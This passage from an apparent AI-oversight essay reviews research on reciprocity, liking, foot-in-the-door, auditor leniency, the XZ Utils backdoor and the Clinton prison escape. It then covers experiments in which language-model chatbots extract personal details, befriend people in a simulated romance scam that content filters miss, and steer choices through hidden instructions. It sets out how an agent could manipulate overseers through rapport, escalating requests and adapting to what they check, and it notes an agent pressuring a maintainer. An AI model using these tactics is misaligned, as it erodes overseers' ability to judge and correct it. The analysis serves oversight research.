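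The talk describes an experiment he had published with two colleagues in *Trick with treat* (Happ, Melzer and Steffgen, 2016). Seven student interviewers asked 1,208 people to answer a two-minute survey about passwords, which included the question "what is your current password?" Everyone received a chocolate in Easter wrapping. One group got it at the start, a second group just before the password question, and the control group at the end, when it could no longer affect their answers.

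The interviewers later asked people whether they had told the truth, and 724 said they had. Among these, 29.8% of the control group had given a password, compared with 39.9% of those who got the chocolate at the start and 47.9% of those who got it just before the question. With groups of this size, chance could explain the eight-point gap between the two groups that got chocolate before the question, so the evidence that timing matters is weaker than the evidence that the chocolate does.

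Most of the others gave a hint about their password. Counting hints, 83% of the control group revealed something, against 88% in each of the other groups. The chocolate therefore persuaded few people who would have refused outright, and mainly led people who would have given a hint to reveal the whole password. Even without a gift, three in ten people gave a stranger their password for a survey.

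The researchers did not verify the passwords. Inventing one is easy, and someone who has just accepted a present may find it awkward to refuse or to admit afterwards that they lied. Some of the difference could therefore come from people making up passwords to be polite. Leaving out the 484 people who didn't confirm that they had been truthful could also have distorted the comparison. But if all of them are counted as having given no real password, the share who gave one is still 27% among people who got chocolate just before the question and 18% in the control group.

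An AI system regularly does favours for people, and an operator whose agent has just saved her from missing a deadline may feel that she owes it something. An experiment with human interviewers can't show whether people feel this kind of debt towards software.

Giving way in a negotiation can also count as a favour. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975), Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues asked students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to go with a group of young offenders on a single two-hour trip to the zoo, and half agreed. When the zoo trip was the only request, 17% agreed. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. The usual explanation is that the person asking seems to have made a concession, so the other person feels obliged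 to make one in return.

Forty-five years later, researchers asked 410 people at the University of Cologne the same questions and found almost the same pattern. In SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, they say their further analyses supported the reciprocity explanation, but they stress that this is one replication of one experiment.

### Liking and similarity

People help those they like, and they tend to like those who resemble them, even in trivial ways. In an experiment by Burger and colleagues (2004), which Dolinski describes, women came to a laboratory for what they thought was a study of personality and star signs. Each met a woman who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers, and who sometimes claimed to have the same birthday. On the way out, this woman asked for comments on an eight-page essay she had written. Of those who thought they shared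 her birthday, 62% agreed, compared with 34% of the others.

Two more experiments by the same team narrowed down the cause. In one, a woman collected money for a sick girl. People gave more if the collector shared their first name, but not if the girl did, so the resemblance had to be to the person asking. In the other, the researchers told participants that they had the same type of fingerprint as the woman with the essay. When they described the type as rare, found in 2% of people, the great majority agreed to help. When they described it as common, about half did, which was not significantly more than in a group that heard nothing about fingerprints.

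There is less evidence for this effect than for door-in-the-face. Van Gelder tried to reproduce it in an undergraduate thesis, *Birds of a Feather*, and found no difference in helping or liking, even though participants had noticed the similarity. One student's experiment can't overturn a series of published experiments, but that series needs a large independent replication.

In a study at a fitness centre, people who learned they shared a birthday with a personal trainer responded more favourably to the trainer's sales pitch. But a personal connection can also produce a bigger backlash when a customer feels mistreated, according to UBC News' *Trivial similarities translate into greater sales but also greater risk* (2009).

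An AI system has no birthday, so it would have to lie to claim the same one as its overseer. Remembering details about her is much easier. Dolinski reports experiments in which a professor met students individually after a first class and then mentioned that he had cookies for sale. In one of them, 77% of the students bought some if he had greeted them by name, compared with 38% if he had said he couldn't remember their name. Even when the students thought he wouldn't find out whether they had bought any, the figures were 64% and 25%.

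People seem more willing to help the particular person who remembered their name. Dolinski tested this with pupils at a Polish secondary school. An intern greeted some pupils by name as they left class, and then either she or a colleague asked them to fill in a long questionnaire at home and return it soon. Pupils greeted by name returned it sooner only if the same intern had made the request. If hearing their names had simply put them in a good mood, which is known to make people more helpful, they should have returned the colleague's questionnaire sooner too.

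Repeating a person's words can have a similar effect. In one experiment Dolinski reviews, waiters who repeated customers' orders word for word received larger tips. Language models routinely remember names and echo people's phrasing, whether or not anyone designed them to win favours that way.

### Small requests that lead to larger ones

In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone obtains a small favour first and then asks for a larger one. Freedman and Fraser named it in 1966, after telephoning American housewives to ask whether several men could come into their homes to list and classify all their household products. About 22% agreed when this was the only request, compared with 53% of women who had answered a few questions about soap a few days earlier.

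To test whether the women had agreed because the caller was no longer a stranger, the researchers had called another group in advance just to tell them about the organisation. Only 28% of this group later agreed to the visit, so it mattered that the other women had already done something and not just received a friendly call.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked householders to put up a large, unsightly road-safety billboard in their front yards. Only 17% agreed when asked directly. Among those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Even an earlier request to sign a petition to keep California beautiful raised the figure to about 47%. A different person made the second request and gave no sign of a link with the first, so rapport with the person asking can't explain the increase. Each group contained only about 20 to 25 people, so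 the exact percentages are uncertain.

Freedman and Fraser thought that people had changed their view of themselves. This idea later became self-perception theory, which holds that people partly work out their own attitudes by watching what they do. Someone who puts up a small sign without pay or pressure concludes that she is someone who supports road safety, and accepting the billboard is then consistent with that view. An operator who has let an agent run tests unsupervised, then edit minor files, may similarly come to see herself as someone who trusts it. On this account, another agent could benefit from that trust without earning it.

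Later research found smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) pooled experiments on both techniques. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley and colleagues, 2012) covered 35 years of work on door-in-the-face. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 37 results on foot-in-the-door requests for help with a good cause. The table converts their results to the standardised effect size d or the nearly identical g. The last column shows roughly how many people would agree when the technique is used, if 30% would agree to the same request without it.

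| Technique | Review | Effect (d or g) | Would agree, instead of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Dillard and colleagues | 0.35 | 44% |
| Foot-in-the-door, good causes | Ferguson and colleagues | 0.44 | 49% |
| Door-in-the-face | Dillard and colleagues | 0.30 | 43% |
| Door-in-the-face, saying yes | Feeley and colleagues | 0.25 | 40% |
| Door-in-the-face, doing it | Feeley and colleagues | 0.10 (not significant) | 34% |

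The foot-in-the-door figures may still be too high. Ferguson and colleagues pooled experiments that averaged fewer than 100 participants. One of their statistical checks suggested that unsuccessful studies may have gone unpublished, although another showed no sign of this.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. If people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, a more demanding first favour should change their attitudes more, but Dillard and colleagues found that it didn't and called the theory seriously flawed. A related theory, cognitive dissonance, holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit their behaviour because inconsistency between the two is uncomfortable. Vaidis and colleagues recently repeated one of its classic tests in many laboratories (*A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*), and their results cast doubt on whether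 that test provides robust evidence for the theory.

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that several processes operate at once and that some of them make people less likely to comply. A first request can make people feel committed, but it can also make them feel pushed, which would explain why the foot-in-the-door technique sometimes fails or backfires. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, note that people can resist a second request if it comes too soon after the first. Dillard and colleagues, however, found no relationship between the delay and the size of the effect.

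### Costly requests and checkable stories

The favours in these experiments were mostly small. Reading an essay takes an hour at most, and the request involving a packet of cookies put no one's job at risk. The habits that Burger and Caldwell describe apply to requests that don't seem worth much thought, so an obviously dangerous request should make people think more carefully. But high stakes don't always have this effect. In another experiment, university staff gave a stranger the keys to their offices.

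The door-in-the-face technique reliably gets people to say yes, but its effect on whether they then do what they promised is less than half as large, and Feeley and colleagues could not distinguish that smaller effect from zero. People seem to agree in the moment and drop out once they have to give something up, such as an afternoon.

An overseer who approves an AI's request usually has no later chance to back out. When she clicks a button to let an agent run a command, the agent does the rest without needing more of her time or another decision from her. The larger effect, on verbal agreement, is therefore probably the better guide to approvals of this kind. A delay between approval and action would give her time to reconsider, though none of these experiments tested that.

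Both techniques also seem to need a good cause. Dillard and colleagues found that neither worked without one, and Ferguson and colleagues studied only requests to help others. Breaking a review rule is not charity, but an agent could present its request as a way to help customers who are waiting for a fix, and the operator might believe it, perhaps correctly.

Whether a person can check a story matters at least as much as how much is at stake. Almost all of the nurses in Hofling's study obeyed a request that could have killed a patient. Most of the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study refused a similar request when they knew the drug and could ask colleagues. If this comparison is a fair guide, high stakes do little to protect an overseer who can't tell whether a request is dangerous.

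### The XZ Utils case

The experiments last minutes or, at most, a few weeks, but in the XZ Utils case someone spent more than two years winning one person's trust. XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files that many versions of the Linux operating system include. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a harmless improvement, and more followed over the next few months. According to Dark Reading's *Attacker Social-Engineered Backdoor Code Into XZ Utils*, Collin eventually began adding these changes to the program.

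From April 2022, other accounts, under names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained that the project was moving too slowly and wanted Collin to take on another maintainer. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that these accounts are widely thought to have been sock puppets, false identities created for the purpose, and that their owners abandoned them afterwards. During the argument, Collin mentioned that Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role. Tan later gained permission to change the code directly and used it to add a backdoor, a hidden way into computers running the program.

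Another group of users then urged the makers of Debian, a popular version of Linux, to include the new release. According to The Intercept (2024), one group pressed for a new maintainer and the other for fast, wide distribution. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, counts Tan himself as one of three identities that pressed for a handover in the summer of 2022.

The backdoor became public on 29 March 2024. In his *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the programmer Russ Cox writes that it appears to be the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. Nobody had become suspicious of Tan's manners before Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while trying to work out why logins on his computer had become slow.

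Several of the mechanisms from the experiments could have contributed. Tan did useful work for nothing, which may have left Collin feeling indebted, and Tan's role grew in small steps. The complaints also made it look as if the program's users agreed that Collin needed help. But nobody can measure how much any of this mattered, and a less psychological explanation is available. Collin was an overworked volunteer who needed help, and Tan was offering it and had shown himself to be capable, with a good record. Many careful maintainers would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

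The early contributions were harmless, so checking them would not have revealed the plan. Tan's good record was real and showed skill, but it was little help in predicting what Tan would do with more power. The complaints were easier to test, because Collin could have asked whether the people behind them had ever contributed anything, or whether anyone knew them.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, faced a cruder attempt. Emails under different names urged it to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in a popular project and to make the sender a maintainer (foundation warning, excerpted in Openwall, 2024). The sender had done little for the project before, and the foundation refused. Two cases can't show that the XZ attacker's months of useful work explain the different outcomes, but that work took the most effort in the attack. An AI agent can produce useful patches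 for many projects at once, and in 2026 one pressured a software maintainer without doing such work first.

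## Do overseers become more lenient as they get to know those they oversee?

Lasse Collin worked with Jia Tan for more than two years, but a single case can't show whether familiarity made him less careful. Factory audits let researchers test for this effect across many auditors, some of whom return to factories they know while others visit for the first time.

Brands that sell clothes, electronics and toys hire auditing companies to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on child labour, pay, working hours and safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012. A few weeks later, the building caught fire and hundreds of people died, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits. To learn what affects the number of violations auditors report, the researchers analysed records from one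 of the world's largest auditing companies, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

Factories that see the same auditor twice may differ from the rest, so Short and colleagues used a statistical model that compares each factory with itself. It compares visits by a team that included someone from an earlier audit with visits by a team of newcomers. The model also adjusts for the number of audits a factory has already had. Factories fix problems once auditors point them out, and an auditor can only return on a later visit, so without that adjustment real improvement would look like leniency. Managers at the auditing company said they assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so they probably weren't sending lenient auditors back on purpose.

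Teams with a returning auditor reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 per audit compared with an average of 6.5, or roughly one fewer for every three or four audits. The table compares this with other differences from the same model.

| Comparison | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent pays for the audit, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
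| The team is all female, not all male | 0.35 more |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| It is the factory's second audit, not its first | 0.9 fewer |

Auditors returning to a factory they knew reported fewer violations. Who paid for the audit doesn't explain this difference, because the model estimates it together with the difference by payer. Long experience in the job doesn't explain it either, since teams with more experienced auditors reported more violations, though the gain shrank as years of experience increased.

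The records don't show why. A returning auditor may recheck last year's problems and overlook new ones, may have come to see things as the managers do, or may be taking bribes. Only the second explanation has much to do with rapport, and nobody measured how well the auditors and managers got on.

Evidence from Florida restaurant inspections suggests that attention affects how many violations inspectors report more than friendship does. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, even after accounting for differences in strictness between inspectors. They ruled out regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the businesses they inspect. They argue instead that inspectors look harder the first time, and that restaurants learn what their own inspector cares about and fix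 those things.

An inspector who keeps visiting the same kitchen could report fewer violations without having become more lenient, because the kitchen has learned to pass her inspection in particular. Similarly, suppose an operator always reads an agent's test results but never opens its configuration files. If the agent adapts to her corrections, its work will improve most where she looks, so she could find fewer problems without having become more lenient.

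### The Clinton prison escape

On the night of 5 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a report on the escape a year later. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*, her investigators conducted more than 175 interviews, including with Sweat and Joyce Mitchell, one of two employees who had helped the prisoners.

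The other was Gene Palmer, an officer at Clinton for 27 years who called himself a "go-to guy" for prisoners. KREM's *5 ways inmates escaped 'Little Siberia' prison* (2016) describes the report's findings about him. Palmer liked the two men's art, and they gave him at least ten paintings and three drawings. He began by getting them art supplies. Later he escorted Matt to his cell by a route that avoided the metal detectors, warned him of possible searches, let the men onto the catwalks behind their cells and arranged for them to have neighboring cells. He also brought in pliers and a screwdriver. Finally, he delivered frozen meat in which Mitchell had hidden saw blades, though he didn't know about the blades, according to the Lake Oconee Breeze (2016).

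Mitchell supervised the tailor shop where Matt and Sweat worked. She brought them home-baked cookies and other food, and soon began a sexual relationship with Matt. He got Sweat to write her love letters. She gave Matt workout gloves in exchange for a painting of her dogs. Then she smuggled in hacksaw blades and glasses with lights on them, and agreed to drive the getaway car. She backed out at the last minute, and the men fled on foot.

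Neither employee would likely have handed over a saw on the first day. Giving a prisoner art supplies or cookies breaks a rule but doesn't seem to endanger anyone, and each later favour was only a little worse than the one before. The favours also made refusing riskier, because an officer who has taken a prisoner around a metal detector has something to hide, and the prisoner knows it. The people in Freedman and Fraser's foot-in-the-door experiments could turn down the billboard without any such risk.

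It is unclear how much of this leniency came from rapport. Palmer received gifts, which are close to payment. Mitchell's colleagues knew her as easy on prisoners before the escape plan began, so Matt and Sweat may mostly have picked an overseer who was already lenient. Supervisors had worried about putting her in the tailor shop but did so because they were short of staff.

Many other staff failed without any sign of having been charmed. Sweat spent about 85 nights outside his cell, exploring the tunnels and cutting through pipes. *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico* (Virtanen, 2016) reports that officers should have made more than 400 bed checks in that time, and that any one of them, done properly, would have revealed that he was missing. Staff were also supposed to search employees' bags but didn't, which let Mitchell bring in tools (WAMC, *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings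 In Clinton Correctional Prison Break*, 2016). One officer who admitted falsifying the record of his rounds told investigators "we got lazy" (quoted in Newser, *Key to Inmates' Storied Escape*, 2016). Staff were still neglecting their duties after the scandal. In 2018 state officials found mattresses, alarm clocks and a hammock that officers at Clinton and another prison had been using to sleep on duty (BTPM, 2018).

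Sweat did, however, rely on knowing how the guards behaved, which didn't require being on good terms with them. He told investigators that he stayed in his cell on the few nights when he didn't know the guards on duty.

A single disaster is little evidence of how often such things happen. Many officers have presumably given a prisoner a small favour that led to nothing worse, and inspectors general don't write reports about those favours. The case does show that even an officer with 27 years of experience can slide in this way.

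### Bias that feels like honest judgement

Palmer must have known that he was breaking rules, but auditors who approve misleading accounts often don't know that they are, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Moore and colleagues argue that pressure builds up gradually on people who go on believing in their own objectivity, a process they call moral seduction. They offer this in place of the usual explanation for why Arthur Andersen approved the books of Enron, an energy company that later collapsed, which is that somebody chose to be corrupt.

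People tend to notice evidence for the conclusion they want to reach and to examine other evidence more critically. They are also more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make the same proposal themselves. Approving proposals is most of an auditor's work, and an operator who clicks "allow" on an agent's plan is in the same position.

Moore and colleagues use an imaginary audit to illustrate how an auditor can gradually become more lenient. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice at the limit of what the rules permit. The next year, the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would raise the question of why the auditor accepted last year's accounts. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding the violation together. Moore and colleagues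 expect this escalation to be strongest when doing the right thing means disappointing people one works with every day and taking a certain loss now, while doing the wrong thing only risks exposure later.

This sequence is a hypothesis, presented without a real audit that followed it year by year. But if it is right, threatening auditors with punishment for dishonesty won't help much, because they don't think they are being dishonest. For the same reason, asking an overseer whether she has become more lenient with her agent would reveal little.

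Three of the same researchers, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), tested parts of the theory in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for the others.

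The eight-point gap is notable because the cases were hypothetical and no real client was waiting for an answer. The auditors also had reason to be on guard against bias, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the statistical evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.037), and nine auditors asked the researchers to leave out their answers. Some participants worked out their own figure before considering whether they agreed with the company's, but this made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that merely going along with a proposal explains the gap.

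That experiment can't show whether the auditors believed their answers. In a second one, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value. They earned extra money if it came close to $14 million, the value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers couldn't drop the bias even when they were paid to be accurate. They also underestimated it. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

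Changing how the researchers paid the advisers made no significant difference to the private estimates. The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 112 people and varied the personal relationship between adviser and client. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns, families and hobbies. This made no significant difference either, although the researchers had predicted that closer relationships would produce more bias.

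With 56 advisers spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes of small talk are very different from six weeks of shared work. Still, it is the closest thing here to a direct test of rapport, and it found no effect of rapport. Taking someone's side was enough to distort people's judgement, whether or not they had got to know that person.

Many overseers of AI systems have taken a side in this sense. The operator in the billing example is supposed to check the agent, but she also answers for the software it maintains and shares in its success. An evaluator whose employer wants to release the model she is testing is in a similar position. Overseeing a less friendly AI might not make either of them more objective.

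### Long relationships in financial auditing

If familiarity weakens judgement, audits should get worse the longer an auditor keeps a client. Moore and colleagues cite several older studies that found this. Later research is divided. Studies of individual audit partners, who lead a company's audit, have variously found that quality falls with time, rises, or rises and then falls.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different companies. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* shows that clients who stay with an auditor for a long time differ from the start from those who soon switch. If well-run companies keep their auditors and troubled ones keep changing them, long relationships will look healthy even if no auditor improves. When the same study followed each pair of client and auditor over time, as Short and colleagues did with factories, it found no evidence that quality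 changed.

One reason may be that familiarity also makes auditors better at their job. A new auditor has to learn how the business works, which records to ask for and whom to ask. In the United States, where the lead partner must hand over a client after five years, audits take more hours after the change. Managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues in interviews that an auditor who knows a factory can finish sooner. An average of no change could therefore mean either that familiarity has no effect or that auditors' greater knowledge offsets a loss of strictness.

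American financial auditors also work under closer scrutiny than most inspectors, because a regulator inspects their work and investors can sue them. This may limit a leniency that would appear elsewhere. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) offers some support for this. It examined what happened after the regulator made firms disclose how long each auditor had served. Audit quality improved, with no strong evidence that it improved more among auditors who had served longest. The likely explanation is that auditors expected more scrutiny regardless of how long they had served, although a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other changes in the same years.

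People have also disagreed about how much proof auditing reform needs. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), who were campaigning for change, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Later findings on tenure support Nelson's caution more than Bazerman and colleagues' view of long relationships. Their argument about who hires and pays the auditor has better support, since factory auditors also report fewer violations when the factory pays them.

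### What carries over to AI systems

An AI agent doesn't normally pay its overseer or offer her a job, but the company that sells it might pay an evaluator, and an operator's career may benefit from the agent's work. Both incentives would make an overseer more likely to say yes to an agent even if she had no rapport with it. Being busy would have the same effect. Staff shortages put Mitchell in the tailor shop, and Short and colleagues controlled for the size of each audit team but had no measure of how rushed its members were. Workload could therefore account for some of the apparent effect of familiarity, both in factories and in software teams.

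Overseers probably also become lenient step by step with AI systems, because the process doesn't depend on who or what is asking. If an operator approved an unreviewed change last month, refusing a similar one this month would suggest that the first approval was a mistake. She may feel less awkward about disappointing a program than a colleague, though, which would weaken the pressure to approve.

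The benefits of long experience carry over less reliably to overseeing AI. A factory changes little between audits, so what an auditor learned there last year is still useful. But a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and an operator who knows the old model's mistakes may then look for the wrong ones.

A model also works at a larger scale than a factory manager, who gets to know only a few auditors, some of whom will dislike him. One model can work with thousands of overseers at once and treat them all in much the same way, so any leniency it produces would tend to go in the same direction. If a thousand operators would each have reported a hundred problems a year, a 4% drop means 4,000 unreported problems, though only four per operator. Replacing an overseer may not remove the leniency either, since the new one may have spent the past year working with the same model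 on another project.

AI systems are much easier to study than prisons in one respect. Scott's investigators had to reconstruct months of favours from interviews with people who had reasons to shade the truth, whereas a company can log every word between an agent and its operator. It could then show a request the operator approved in week six to someone who has never worked with the agent, and see whether that person would also approve it. This isn't possible with factory inspections, because a second inspector can't go back and see the factory as it was on the day of the first visit. But the logs only help if somebody makes the comparison. Clinton also had records of its night rounds, and some officers had filled them in without doing the rounds.

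## Can AI systems turn rapport into disclosure and compliance?

The interviewers, fundraisers and factory managers in the earlier research were all people. Newer experiments use language models instead, and these models have got members of the public to tell them things, agree with them and do them small favours. But warmth seems to explain only part of these results, and the favours were smaller than most of those an overseer could grant.

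### Chatbots that ask for personal details

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) had 502 people each chat with one of 12 chatbots about anything they liked. The researchers made the chatbots by pairing each of three openly available language models with each of four sets of written instructions. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but thought the study was about their experience of using it.

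The benign instructions were only to chat. The direct instructions were to keep asking for personal details, and the user-benefit instructions were to help with the person's request before asking. The reciprocal instructions were also to help before asking, but they added most of what people usually mean by building rapport. The chatbot responded with sympathy, accepted what people said without judgment, told short stories about others in similar situations and promised confidentiality.

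Software then counted the personal details in each conversation in 103 categories, from age to credit card number. The benign chatbots collected almost nothing. The reciprocal ones collected significantly more, but the direct and user-benefit ones collected more still, with no significant difference between those two. The paper charts these amounts but doesn't give averages.

Rapport made people mind the questions less and answer them more truthfully, though it didn't produce the most answers. Participants thought the reciprocal chatbots were less of a privacy risk than the direct and user-benefit ones, and trusted them about as much as the benign ones. The chatbots built to collect personal details all asked for them about equally often, yet people showed discomfort in 34% of the direct conversations and 19% of the user-benefit ones, and nobody reported any with the reciprocal chatbots.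 One person who had talked to a direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated."

To find out who had lied, Zhan and colleagues compared what a sample of participants had told the chatbot with what they had told the recruitment website. They confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one, but the benign chatbots rarely asked for anything, so people had little reason to lie to them.

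An evaluator who notices that a model is trying to get information out of her can refuse to answer or lie. If she doesn't notice, she will probably tell the truth. The Scharff technique also aims to go unnoticed in this way. A few details from a pleasant conversation could therefore be more useful than many from a pushy one.

It is less clear that sympathy made the difference. Participants also said that the reciprocal chatbots' questions followed naturally from the conversation, whereas the other chatbots might respond to a question about changing jobs by asking for a name and age. In the three-part model of rapport, this is coordination rather than positivity, which fits the findings from police officers' calls with informants. A few participants found the chatbot's stories about others "inauthentic".

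The researchers also gave 50 new people an optional web form that asked for similar details in return for a more personal chat. Only 24% filled in any of it. Of the people who talked to the largest model, 93% gave personal details to the reciprocal version and 97.5% to the user-benefit version. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because these two versions had collected the most details and because people can skip a form with one click but feel rude ignoring a question in a conversation. Most of what people revealed was also fairly harmless, such as their age, hobbies and country.

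The largest model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, got people to disclose more than the two smaller ones did. All three are far weaker than the models that companies now use as agents, so the results may understate how much a current model could collect.

### Getting one particular fact

An overseer's secrets are usually specific, such as a password or which task is a test. Getting an overseer to talk freely helps a model learn such a secret only if the model can steer the conversation towards it. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of steering with 84 people in China, most of them students, who each had nine conversations about their studies, work or daily life.

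In the part of the study most relevant to oversight, the chatbot tried to elicit one category of information, such as finances, health or login details. The most elaborate version estimated from the conversation how willing and able the person was to share. It then chose among four approaches, such as changing the topic gradually or inventing a reason for asking, and reworded its reply to sound less intrusive. A comparison chatbot sought the same information and reworded its replies in the same way, but did not use the four approaches.

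The adaptive chatbot obtained its target type of information in 73% of conversations, against 33% for the comparison chatbot. Of the four approaches used alone, invented reasons worked best, at 63%, while gradual changes of topic succeeded in 50%. In one conversation, a student gave a phone number to receive study reminders from a service that the chatbot had made up. This suggests that an invented reason can work better than gentle conversation for extracting a specific fact, though the groups were too small to be sure how the approaches rank.

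The exact figures may be unreliable. Seven versions of the chatbot and two kinds of aim make 14 conditions, so if the groups were equal, each had only six people. The paper also gives the comparison chatbot's success rate as 20% in one place and 33% in another. It reports that the version that appealed to what other people do succeeded in 53.5% of conversations but obtained an average of only 0.31 pieces of the wanted information per conversation. Since every success requires at least one piece, the two numbers can't both be right if they count the same conversations. The researchers also did not check whether the details were true, and many participants in the 502-person study had made theirs up.

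People didn't seem to notice what the chatbot was doing. They rated the adaptive version about as highly as the comparison version for trust and satisfaction when it sought specific information, and higher when it sought personal details of any kind. Some said they took its questions as a sign that it wanted to help them properly. One participant told Zhang and colleagues, "I feel hard to refuse the chatbot due to its enthusiastic appearance." This suggests that at least some people feel awkward about refusing software, as they would with a person.

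### A week of friendly messages

These conversations lasted minutes, but an operator may work with the same agent for weeks. The closest experiment to that comes from research on romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend someone by text message over weeks or months and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether a language model could do the befriending.

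Twenty-two volunteers each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two new acquaintances for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent, built on the commercial models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that imitated the way people text. The other was a person from the university with six hours of training. Both followed a plan the researchers had adapted from scammers' handbooks and kept the friendship platonic.

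At the end of the week, participants filled in questionnaires about each partner. They trusted the model more overall (p = 0.007), most clearly in emotional trust and a sense of connection, the parts closest to rapport. The difference in how reliable the partners seemed was smaller and could be due to chance. One participant called the model's company "almost addictive".

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, ten (46%) complied with the model's request and four (18%) complied with the human partner's.

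A model kept up a human identity for a week, won real affection and got about ten of 22 people to do something they hadn't planned to do. This shows that such influence is possible, but the sample is too small to show how often it would happen elsewhere. Ten out of 22 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 27% and 65%.

The comparison with humans is weaker still. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, a gap this lopsided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would arise about 18% of the time. In addition, the model recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, for different reasons.

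The model was also more available than the human partners, who were doing this as part of their jobs. It had no other work to do and tried to restart conversations that went quiet, and participants sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. People may have trusted the model more because it was always available, as an AI agent at work would also be.

The request was small, since installing an app takes a minute, anyone can delete it afterwards, and people in a university study can assume that nobody will harm them. People who agreed were complying, but they hardly conceded anything, because no rule forbade it and few would have had a firm view against it beforehand. Gressel and colleagues say the rates don't predict how many people would lose money to such a scam.

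The researchers also tested whether content filters, which scan messages for harmful material, would catch the friendly stages of the scam. They had a model write 250 week-long dialogues covering those stages and ran them through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. None of the filters correctly identified any of the dialogues. OpenAI's flagged 19% of them, but only because it misclassified innocent remarks as something like harassment. Meta's filter caught 98% of a set of invented tax scams, which contain threats and demands, so it could detect fraud when individual messages looked fraudulent.

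The test was difficult for the filters because nobody in the dialogues had asked for money yet. A filter that flagged a stranger's kindness would also flag many real friendships. But a filter that checks one message at a time would be just as unlikely to flag an agent's thanks, jokes and remembered details.

### Hidden aims

The model in the fraud experiment asked for something openly, but a model can also influence a decision by giving slanted advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people made-up situations where they had to choose a product or decide how to cope with an emotional problem. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again.

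One group's assistant tried to help. Another group's had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third group's had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional situations, 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the assistant that had only the hidden instruction, compared with 13% with the helpful one. For purchases, about 61% shifted with the hidden instruction alone. The paper gives the helpful assistant's figure for purchases as 28% in its results and 36% in its summary, but the gap is large either way.

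The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people changed their choice. When the assistant had the list, it mostly picked pleasant tactics. In the emotional situations, 46% of its replies tried to make the person feel good, and 5% tried to make them feel guilty. Most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful. In the emotional situations, they rated the manipulative assistant without the list about as helpful as the honest one.

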